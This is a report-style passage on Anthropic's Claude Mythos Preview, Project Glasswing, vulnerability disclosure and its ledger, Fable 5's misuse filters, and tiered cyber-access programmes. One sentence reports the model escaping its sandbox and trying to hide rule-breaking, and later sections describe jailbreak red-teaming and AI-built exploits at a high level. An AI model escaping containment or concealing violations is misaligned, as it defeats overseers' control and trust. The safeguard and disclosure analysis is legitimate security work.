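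The same mix-up affected comparisons with OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks, and that its release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI found that the early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, and that some of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on the harder new benchmarks.

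Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were also searching far harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages here were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

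Observers also disagreed about whether the model broke with the general trend in AI. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster rate, but the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was roughly on trend given its larger size, but had still crossed a threshold at which its hacking ability became "quite scary". The decision to withhold the model depended on that threshold rather than the pace of progress.

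### Publicity and cheaper models

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the launch "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. In the same post, he accepted that the model wrote effective exploits without human involvement and that people who were panicking were right about the problem. Anthropic did benefit from announcing that its product was too powerful to sell to everyone, but its motive does not affect whether the model was dangerous, and the results from the AI Security Institute do not depend on Anthropic's word.

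Others with no stake in the company supported the restriction. The software developer Simon Willison published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) on the day of the announcement. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that the partner programme was "really necessary", because open-weight models would be as good at finding flaws within about six months.

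Schneier (2026) took a harder line in June. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details of what it had found. The objection is fair, even though publishing unfixed flaws would have been reckless. But the lack of data also counts against Schneier's own claim because, as a reader commented under the post, nobody without the data could be sure that Anthropic was wrong.

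Much of the scepticism came from experiments by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or cheap models the code containing two of Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including an open-weight model costing $0.11 per million tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word). Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and another explained it partly.

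These models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview did, because Fort had already isolated the relevant code and did not ask them to build working exploits. When AISLE later showed six models the repaired FreeBSD code, most still reported a flaw in it, and only one was right every time. A tool with that many false alarms would waste a lot of maintainers' time.

AISLE tried to answer these criticisms with a simple program that used cheap models to scan whole files and then filter their own reports. Fort reported in *System Over Model* that each of six models found the FreeBSD flaw at least once in three runs, and only one wrongly flagged the repaired version. The program also found previously unknown bugs in FreeBSD, some of which the maintainers confirmed. The experiments cost under $100 in total. Fort argued that "you don't make software safer by hiding the tools that find its flaws".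 AISLE did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a less successful attempt by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools. Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open models the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and told them to look for vulnerabilities, but none identified either flaw. AISLE's program had supplied more guidance on what to look for, which probably explains much of the difference. The essay also notes that Schneier reportedly advises AISLE, and that AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that defenders do not need Mythos Preview.

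Mythos Preview also had disappointing results on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier AI tools and called the launch a marketing stunt. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and does far less than a browser or an operating system, so there may have been little left to find. In Mozilla's Firefox browser, by contrast, the model found hundreds of flaws.

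The sceptics had a good case on discovery, because defenders and attackers could already find many serious flaws with cheap models and well-designed tools, and restricting Mythos Preview did not prevent that. The sceptics' evidence was much weaker on exploitation, which had worried Anthropic most. On ExploitBench, a test using 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control with 16 to 18 of them, while GPT-5.5 managed one or two. AISLE's experiments had not tested this ability, and Fort acknowledged that Mythos Preview stood out from other models in the most inventive part of building an exploit.

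### When Anthropic owed a public account of the risks

Anthropic published its discussion of the model's risks on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began and several weeks after the first partners received access. Critics argued that the company's own policy had required it to publish the discussion earlier.

The policy required such a discussion whenever Anthropic publicly deployed a model "significantly more capable" than those in its latest Risk Report. Anthropic agreed that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable, so the dispute is about whether giving it to partners was public deployment. On an ordinary reading, a model is publicly deployed when any member of the public can use it. If so, the rule did not apply and Anthropic published the discussion voluntarily.

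But Anthropic cited this rule in the system card when explaining its risk assessment, although the public could not use the model on 7 April either. If access for selected partners triggered the rule that day, it should also have done so several weeks before. Anthropic might reply that it had copied the passage from an earlier system card, or written it while still planning an ordinary release. That would explain the wording, but the policy would still have a gap, because it set rules for internal models and public ones without specifying which applied to a model shared only with selected outsiders. The gap matters because the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, and a misbehaving model could have damaged their systems, affecting much of the internet.

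The critics' other argument relied on the 30-day rule for internal models, which at the time covered any model that posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Counted from 24 February, the 30 days ended in late March. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as higher than before but still very low, so each side can cite the rating. The policy did not define "significant" or set a date by which the company had to decide whether the rule covered a model. It is therefore hard to show that Anthropic broke the rule, but the company could have delayed the deadline by delaying that decision.

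Anthropic's staff and partners were already using the model before the public learned about its sandbox escape and its attempts to hide rule-breaking. Publishing earlier would have revealed little about hacking.

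## Project Glasswing: sharing a withheld model with selected defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme for sharing the model with selected organisations but not the public. Anthropic wanted to give these defenders a head start in finding and repairing flaws in important software. In June, it expected that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

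### Members, money and terms

Anthropic named twelve launch members, including itself. The others were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Members could scan their own programs and open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

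Anthropic gave members access for defensive work. It expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing their source code, secure the devices on their networks, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks on an organisation's own systems). An attacker would do many of the same things. Anthropic monitored members' requests but did not block them, so it relied mainly on members to follow the limits on use.

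Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free credits for using the model, largely to find flaws. Its search of OpenBSD had cost under $20,000, so the credits could pay for about 5,000 searches of that size. After the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million, one twenty-fifth of the maximum credits, to help volunteer open-source maintainers handle the reports. Of this, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, which fund and coordinate security work on open-source projects, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

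At first, members had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, Anthropic said participants had asked for this restriction. Critics feared that smaller organisations would remain exposed to threats that members already knew about. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic US congressman, wrote to Dario Amodei in May that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others".

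Anthropic changed the terms that month to let members share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, provided they followed the usual rules of responsible disclosure. Members could also share the programme's tools and code and disclose their membership, according to Quartz (2026). This removed the most serious objection to the original terms, but members still decided what to share and when. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* noted critics' complaint that a few dozen organisations still saw the model's results before everyone else.

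### Who was left out

Anthropic had good reason to begin with large software suppliers, because when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. This reason applies less to a bank, whose systems mostly serve the bank itself and its customers. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named members, and its competitors wanted the same chance to check their own systems.

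Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026) reported that banks were scrambling for access by 20 April, and that Deutsche Bank's chief executive said everyone was trying to get it. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said the next day that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions". Nagel also wanted to prevent misuse of the technology, but the two aims conflict because every additional user is another possible source of misuse.

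Anthropic had promised to widen access. On 16 April its head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said that British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Reuters's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) cited sources who said that banks elsewhere in Europe might wait days or weeks. Banks in the European Union were still waiting on 19 May, when Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) described a plan for Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. A briefing could warn banks about the threat, but it would not let them use the model to search their own code.

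European governments were also left out. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers met to discuss their lack of access while the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations. But the UK's AI Security Institute had been able to test the model. Anthropic did not attend a European Parliament hearing on Mythos on 6 May, citing short notice. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the parliament, called this "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

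At the start of June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Glasswing. In September, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, a later model (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026).

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. Many were in industries that had few members until then, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations where an attack on their code could cause a catastrophe. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

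That criterion favours large suppliers and leaves out most small firms and volunteer projects. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme. Carlini and colleagues advised everyone else to start with models already on sale, which could find many flaws even if they were poor at exploiting them. Glasswing had about 200 members after the expansion, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October, Anthropic moved existing members into one tier of a larger programme for vetted security professionals.

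### Unauthorised access

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people outside the programme, who were users of a private online forum, had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had some access through that job. Fortune (2026) reported that the group also guessed where to find the model, using details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. According to The Next Web, it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond those systems or affected Anthropic's core systems.

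IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) pointed out that the group had relied on well-known techniques and on the familiar risk that contractors pose. The group had apparently not needed to steal the model's weights. However carefully Anthropic chooses organisations, it does not choose their employees or suppliers. A weakness in the accounts or systems of anyone who helps to provide or use the model can therefore give outsiders access.

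Because the weights had not leaked, Anthropic could still cut the group off. But the group reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch, and criminals with the same access could have used that time to find flaws and write exploits. The incident also shows a risk of widening access, as the banks and governments wanted. The organisations Anthropic added in June had to meet its security requirements before they could use the model.

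### From a suspected flaw to a published one

Members that find flaws in their own products can fix them and release updates without involving anyone else. Flaws in open-source software take longer to fix, because the finder usually has to persuade somebody else to do it. Anthropic has been scanning open-source projects separately from its partners' work, and handles most serious findings in five steps.

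1. Researchers put a program in a sandbox and ask copies of the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain one, and each copy starts with a different file. Another copy then judges whether each reported bug is real and important.
2. One of six outside security firms, or sometimes Anthropic, tries to reproduce the flaw. If it is real, the reviewers rate its severity. This sorting of reports is called triage, and the flaws that look most serious go first.
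3. Anthropic or the firm checks whether a fix already exists and sends the maintainers a private report. Anthropic's policy is to say that AI found the flaw, suggest a fix where possible, and agree a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.
4. The maintainers write a fix, test it and release it. For a high- or critical-severity flaw this took two weeks on average in the programme's early months.
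5. Anthropic publishes the details, normally 90 days after discovery. If the maintainers release a fix sooner, it waits about 45 days from then so that users can install it.

Many reports go to maintainers without the outside check. On 2 November, Anthropic's progress dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, 3,225 of them directly. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, though Anthropic warns on the dashboard that these may include false alarms. Sending unchecked findings is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's general policy, set out in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, that a human security researcher confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic's own staff may have checked some of the direct reports, but the dashboard does not show how many.

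### Proving possession of a secret flaw

Anthropic has to keep a flaw secret between discovery and publication, but it also wants to be able to prove later that it knew about the flaw. To do this, it publishes cryptographic hashes, such as the short codes it released in April. Changing even one character in a file produces a completely different hash.

Suppose the model finds a flaw in a photo viewer. Anthropic writes a report, computes its hash and publishes only the hash. Attackers learn nothing about the photo viewer, because they have no practical way to reconstruct the report from its hash. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaw, Anthropic publishes the report, and anyone can check it against the hash. A match shows that Anthropic had that exact report when it published the hash, because nobody can feasibly write a different one with the same hash.

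Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies the file's format, including the order of the fields and the absence of spaces, because a stray space would change the hash. The file describes the flaw and gives its location, its severity ratings and the steps to reproduce it, along with a separate hash of the program that demonstrates it. This detail also helps keep the flaw secret. If the file contained only a project's name and a type of flaw, an attacker could hash likely combinations until one matched.

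Anthropic lists the hashes in a public ledger and adds information in stages. Before Anthropic reports a flaw, the entry shows only the hash and a date. After the report, the entry also shows the flaw's status and severity. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw, and readers can then usually download the original file and check it against the hash. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding, so it cannot hide a mistake by deleting the entry.

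Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that an outsider could not rule out that the files behind the April hashes were empty. The dates come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash, so an outsider can be sure only that each file existed by the time its hash appeared in public.

### What partners and the open-source scan found

Anthropic reported in its 22 May update that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The total came from the partners, and outsiders could not check it.

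Mozilla reported that it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This self-reported result is only a partial check, but it is some of the best evidence for the programme because the people responsible for the software accepted the findings and fixed the flaws.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers, but Computing reported that Cloudflare itself had warned of many false alarms that people had to review, especially in C and C++ programs, where memory errors are common. Both statements could be true if human testers also raise many false alarms. Cloudflare also found that the model could combine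 minor bugs into a working attack, while other leading models found some of the same bugs but could not turn them into exploits.

In its separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Anthropic had found 23,019 suspected flaws by 22 May. The model rated the severity of 6,202 of these as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 were real flaws of that severity.

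One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The model wrote an exploit that let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A fake bank site could then have looked genuine to anyone whose device relied on the library. The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

Anthropic had by then reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

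### Why the totals differ

In September, the security company VulnCheck published *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). It found that Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings but had put only 2,736 in its public ledger and marked only 202 as fixed. VulnCheck repeated the count in November. The table compares VulnCheck's counts from the ledger with Anthropic's own totals, all for the open-source scan.

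| What the figure counts | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected flaws, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched, by Anthropic's total | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Entries in the public ledger | – | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Ledger entries marked fixed | – | 202 | 217 |
| Ledger entries withdrawn or marked as duplicates | – | 247 | 2,073 |

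These rows exclude the 10,000 flaws that partners found. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the work. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the dashboard does not show it, so the figure of 202 is not the number of flaws that Glasswing fixed.

The share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched is a fairer measure of repairs than 202 out of 26,153. Anthropic counts every distinct suspicion as one of the 26,153 candidates, and nobody had yet checked most of them or told a maintainer. The share patched was 6% on 22 May, when Anthropic had reported flaws to 281 projects, and 12% on 2 November, when it had reported flaws to 680. The true share may be somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

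Most of the ledger matches the dashboard once withdrawn and duplicate entries are removed. That leaves 5,276 of November's 7,349 entries, close to the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported. The other 189 are probably flaws it was about to report. The counts of fixed flaws are harder to reconcile. In September Garrity noticed that Anthropic's total of 421 patches was more than twice the 202 marked in the ledger, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. Anthropic may add a patch to its total as soon as the patch appears, but mark the entry as fixed only when it reveals the details. This is a guess, because Anthropic's glossary does not define the label.

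The gap affects how bad the recent record looks. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) stressed that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September. That is correct for the ledger, but Anthropic's own total of patches rose by 208 over the same period, which is still small compared with the number of new findings. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) also used VulnCheck's lower figure.

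VulnCheck found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. They made up about 0.5% of the year's entries, and attackers were known to have used only two of the flaws. VulnCheck took this as a sign that the findings were underwhelming. But the programme aims to stop attackers from using the flaws, so the small number used could also mean that it worked.

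Anthropic says that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, but this figure includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. It shows that the model seldom reports a nonexistent bug, but is weaker evidence that maintainers will find the reports useful. Garrity also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic says the ratings differ because maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model does not have.

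Anthropic promised in April to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and on the flaws fixed. Its 22 May update met the deadline and covered some of this, but Anthropic called it an initial report and promised much more detail later. No fuller report seems to have appeared by July. Anthropic also did not update the ledger between 22 May and late summer. In June, Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Many maintainers were then still within their own 90-day deadlines, but by November those deadlines could no longer explain why the oldest flaws remained unfixed.

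### Why fixing became the limit

The model can search thousands of files at once, and Anthropic can search more by paying for more computing power. A person then has to reproduce each finding, judge its importance and write a clear report. A maintainer has to understand the cause, design a fix that doesn't break anything else, and test it. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Low-quality AI-written bug reports were already taking up their time, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

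Companies that repair their own code can patch flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, which used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to these companies not having to go through volunteer maintainers and coordinated disclosure, a delay that a stronger model would not have removed.

A backlog of unreported flaws also wastes effort. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. VulnCheck reported that in one case the security company AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic's totals of reported flaws fell between October and November, after it discovered that many of its entries were duplicates.

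Mythos Preview also gives users less time to install a patch after it is released. Carlini and colleagues showed that the model could develop an exploit from a flaw's public identifier and the corrected code. One such exploit, which gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

Anthropic had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). To try to get around this limit, in October it launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models if they sign up. The scanner sends its reports without human review, as Kovacs (2026) explained in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*.

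This gets findings to maintainers sooner but leaves the maintainers to check them. The curl project, which had already received several false alarms from Mythos Preview, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. A project with spare staff might accept that many rejected reports to get the other 15, but checking them all could take up time that a single volunteer needs for repairs.

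Other efforts aim to bring in more people to help. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites on 25 June. Akrites gives critical open-source projects a shared team for responding to security reports and a single process for disclosing flaws.

Anthropic is also shortening its deadlines. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for high or critical severity flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is released, if that is sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers will soon be able to find the same flaws themselves. Repairs take two weeks on average, so 30 days is enough for one serious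 flaw, but a small project that receives dozens at once may not fix them all in time.

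## Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's cyber models: release in tiers

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class under two names. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which had misuse classifiers that pass some requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the hacking filters lifted, and at first only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic expected them to find it about as good as Mythos Preview, or somewhat better. For a million tokens, Anthropic charged $10 for input and $50 for output with either version, under half of what Mythos Preview had cost. A US government order on 12 June interrupted access to both.

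Most customers wanted such a model for work unrelated to hacking. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Withholding Mythos Preview had kept abilities like this from the public along with the dangerous ones. Filtering requests by topic let Anthropic sell most of the model's abilities and withhold the rest.

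### How the filters work

Fable 5's classifiers are separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, requests about biology and chemistry, and requests that seem to be part of an attempt at distillation. If they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. For example, if someone asks Fable 5 to redesign the menus of a photo viewer and then to write an exploit for a flaw in the viewer, Fable 5 redesigns the menus and Opus 4.8 answers the second request. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8, the older model, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the most dangerous requests.

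Handing a request to Opus 4.8 inconveniences an innocent user less than refusing it, because that model can still give a useful answer to most harmless questions. Anthropic could therefore set the filters cautiously. The hacking filter covers exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one computer to the next.

The biology filter was broader still. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed on most requests about biology and chemistry. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 had done better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic planned to lift the biology filter, but not the hacking filter,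 for a small number of approved life scientists.

The distillation filter protects the other two filters, because a rival that trained its own model on Fable 5's answers could release one that is nearly as capable and has no filters.

Anthropic also began keeping all requests to these models and their answers for 30 days, including those from business customers. Some attacks are visible only across many requests that each look harmless alone. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned business customers that they now faced both safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" of their data.

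Anthropic had first tried the filters on less capable models, as it had promised in April. Opus 4.6 had no filters that blocked hacking requests, but Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did. Security professionals whose work the filters interrupted could apply to a free Cyber Verification Program. According to the software security company Cycode, which joined the program, Anthropic always blocked activities with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, but let approved users do dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it. By June, Anthropic therefore had experience with the filters and with deciding who should be exempt.

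### False alarms and resistance to misuse

Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It is also an average over all customers, most of whom never mention exploits or viruses. A biologist would trigger the filters in most sessions about work. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters were stricter than they should be and that some users would find them frustrating.

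Fable 5 made no progress on tests of hacking skill when Anthropic set the filters to block requests instead of passing them on. Nobody tried to get around the filters in these tests, so the results show that the filters recognised the relevant tasks, but not how well they would withstand a determined attacker.

Anthropic paid outsiders to search for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards across many requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Other outside testers also failed to find one for long tasks, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. An external partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

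These results are good for a new safeguard, but the institute's progress matters more than the clean results, because attackers can work for far more than 1,000 hours and only one of them has to succeed. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could spot an attack before anyone used it on a large scale. That is one reason it wanted to keep 30 days of data.

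### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic kept the split between Fable and Mythos in versions 5.1 and 5.2, and released 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. It also shows that Fable's additional filters made little difference on a test of scientific research tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

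By then the restricted model was no longer the only one that could do harm. The table gives scores on two cybersecurity tests.

| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| Opus 5.5, without its filters | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |

Opus 5.5 was on general sale, but without its filters it did better on both tests than a Mythos model that only vetted organisations could use. In October Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, called Opus 5.5 "our most capable cyber model yet". Withholding one exceptional model could no longer keep these capabilities from the public, so Anthropic needed filters on all its strong models and a way to lift them for approved users.

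### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic first widened access without letting new users give the model instructions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published by Anthropic on 21 August, argued that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a finished patch or security alert has much less opportunity to do this. Business customers could now have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security, which returned a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A person had to approve each patch. Security companies were to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

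On 6 October Anthropic opened direct access to applicants. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explained that its generally available models blocked most cybersecurity work because attackers and defenders use the same skills, but that defenders also needed the strongest tools. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had by then helped find more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. The new programme replaced a single level of access with three tiers, all including the Mythos models. Later changes to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* added the user limits and waiting times in the table.

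| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work unlocked | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
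| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are running late | None |

Individuals prove their identity with government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their work, and organisations confirm that they have certain security controls. Organisations in Red Team Access must also run background checks on users and have them work from devices the organisation controls.

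Red Team applicants must also show that attacking systems is their real job. A penetration testing firm can do so with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent, redacted client document. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation with the US government. Glasswing's existing members moved into this tier without a new review for current models.

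Anthropic may turn an organisation down because of the laws where it operates or the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Approved users still cannot use the models to mount denial-of-service attacks, destroy data on a large scale or help with extortion. The programme leaves the biology filters in place, and a security firm needs separate approval before using its access for client work.

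### OpenAI's route

OpenAI had begun to vet users before the public knew about Mythos Preview. On 5 February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced stronger safeguards for all users of GPT-5.3-Codex and a trial of wider access for trusted defenders. A week after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model that refused vetted users less often. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI was shifting from restricting what its models could do to verifying who used them. It planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

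| Date (2026) | Model | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted applicants |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Limited preview, with a stronger version in June |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved customers in the Daybreak Red tier |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | A selected group within Daybreak Red, then the whole tier |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced the May preview. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that the June version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, above Mythos Preview's 83%, though the two companies ran the test separately.

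In August OpenAI divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two barriers between a user and an exploit. Filters outside the model screen requests, and OpenAI has trained the model to refuse some of those that get through. Daybreak Blue removes the filters for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, but the model still refuses the most dangerous requests. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

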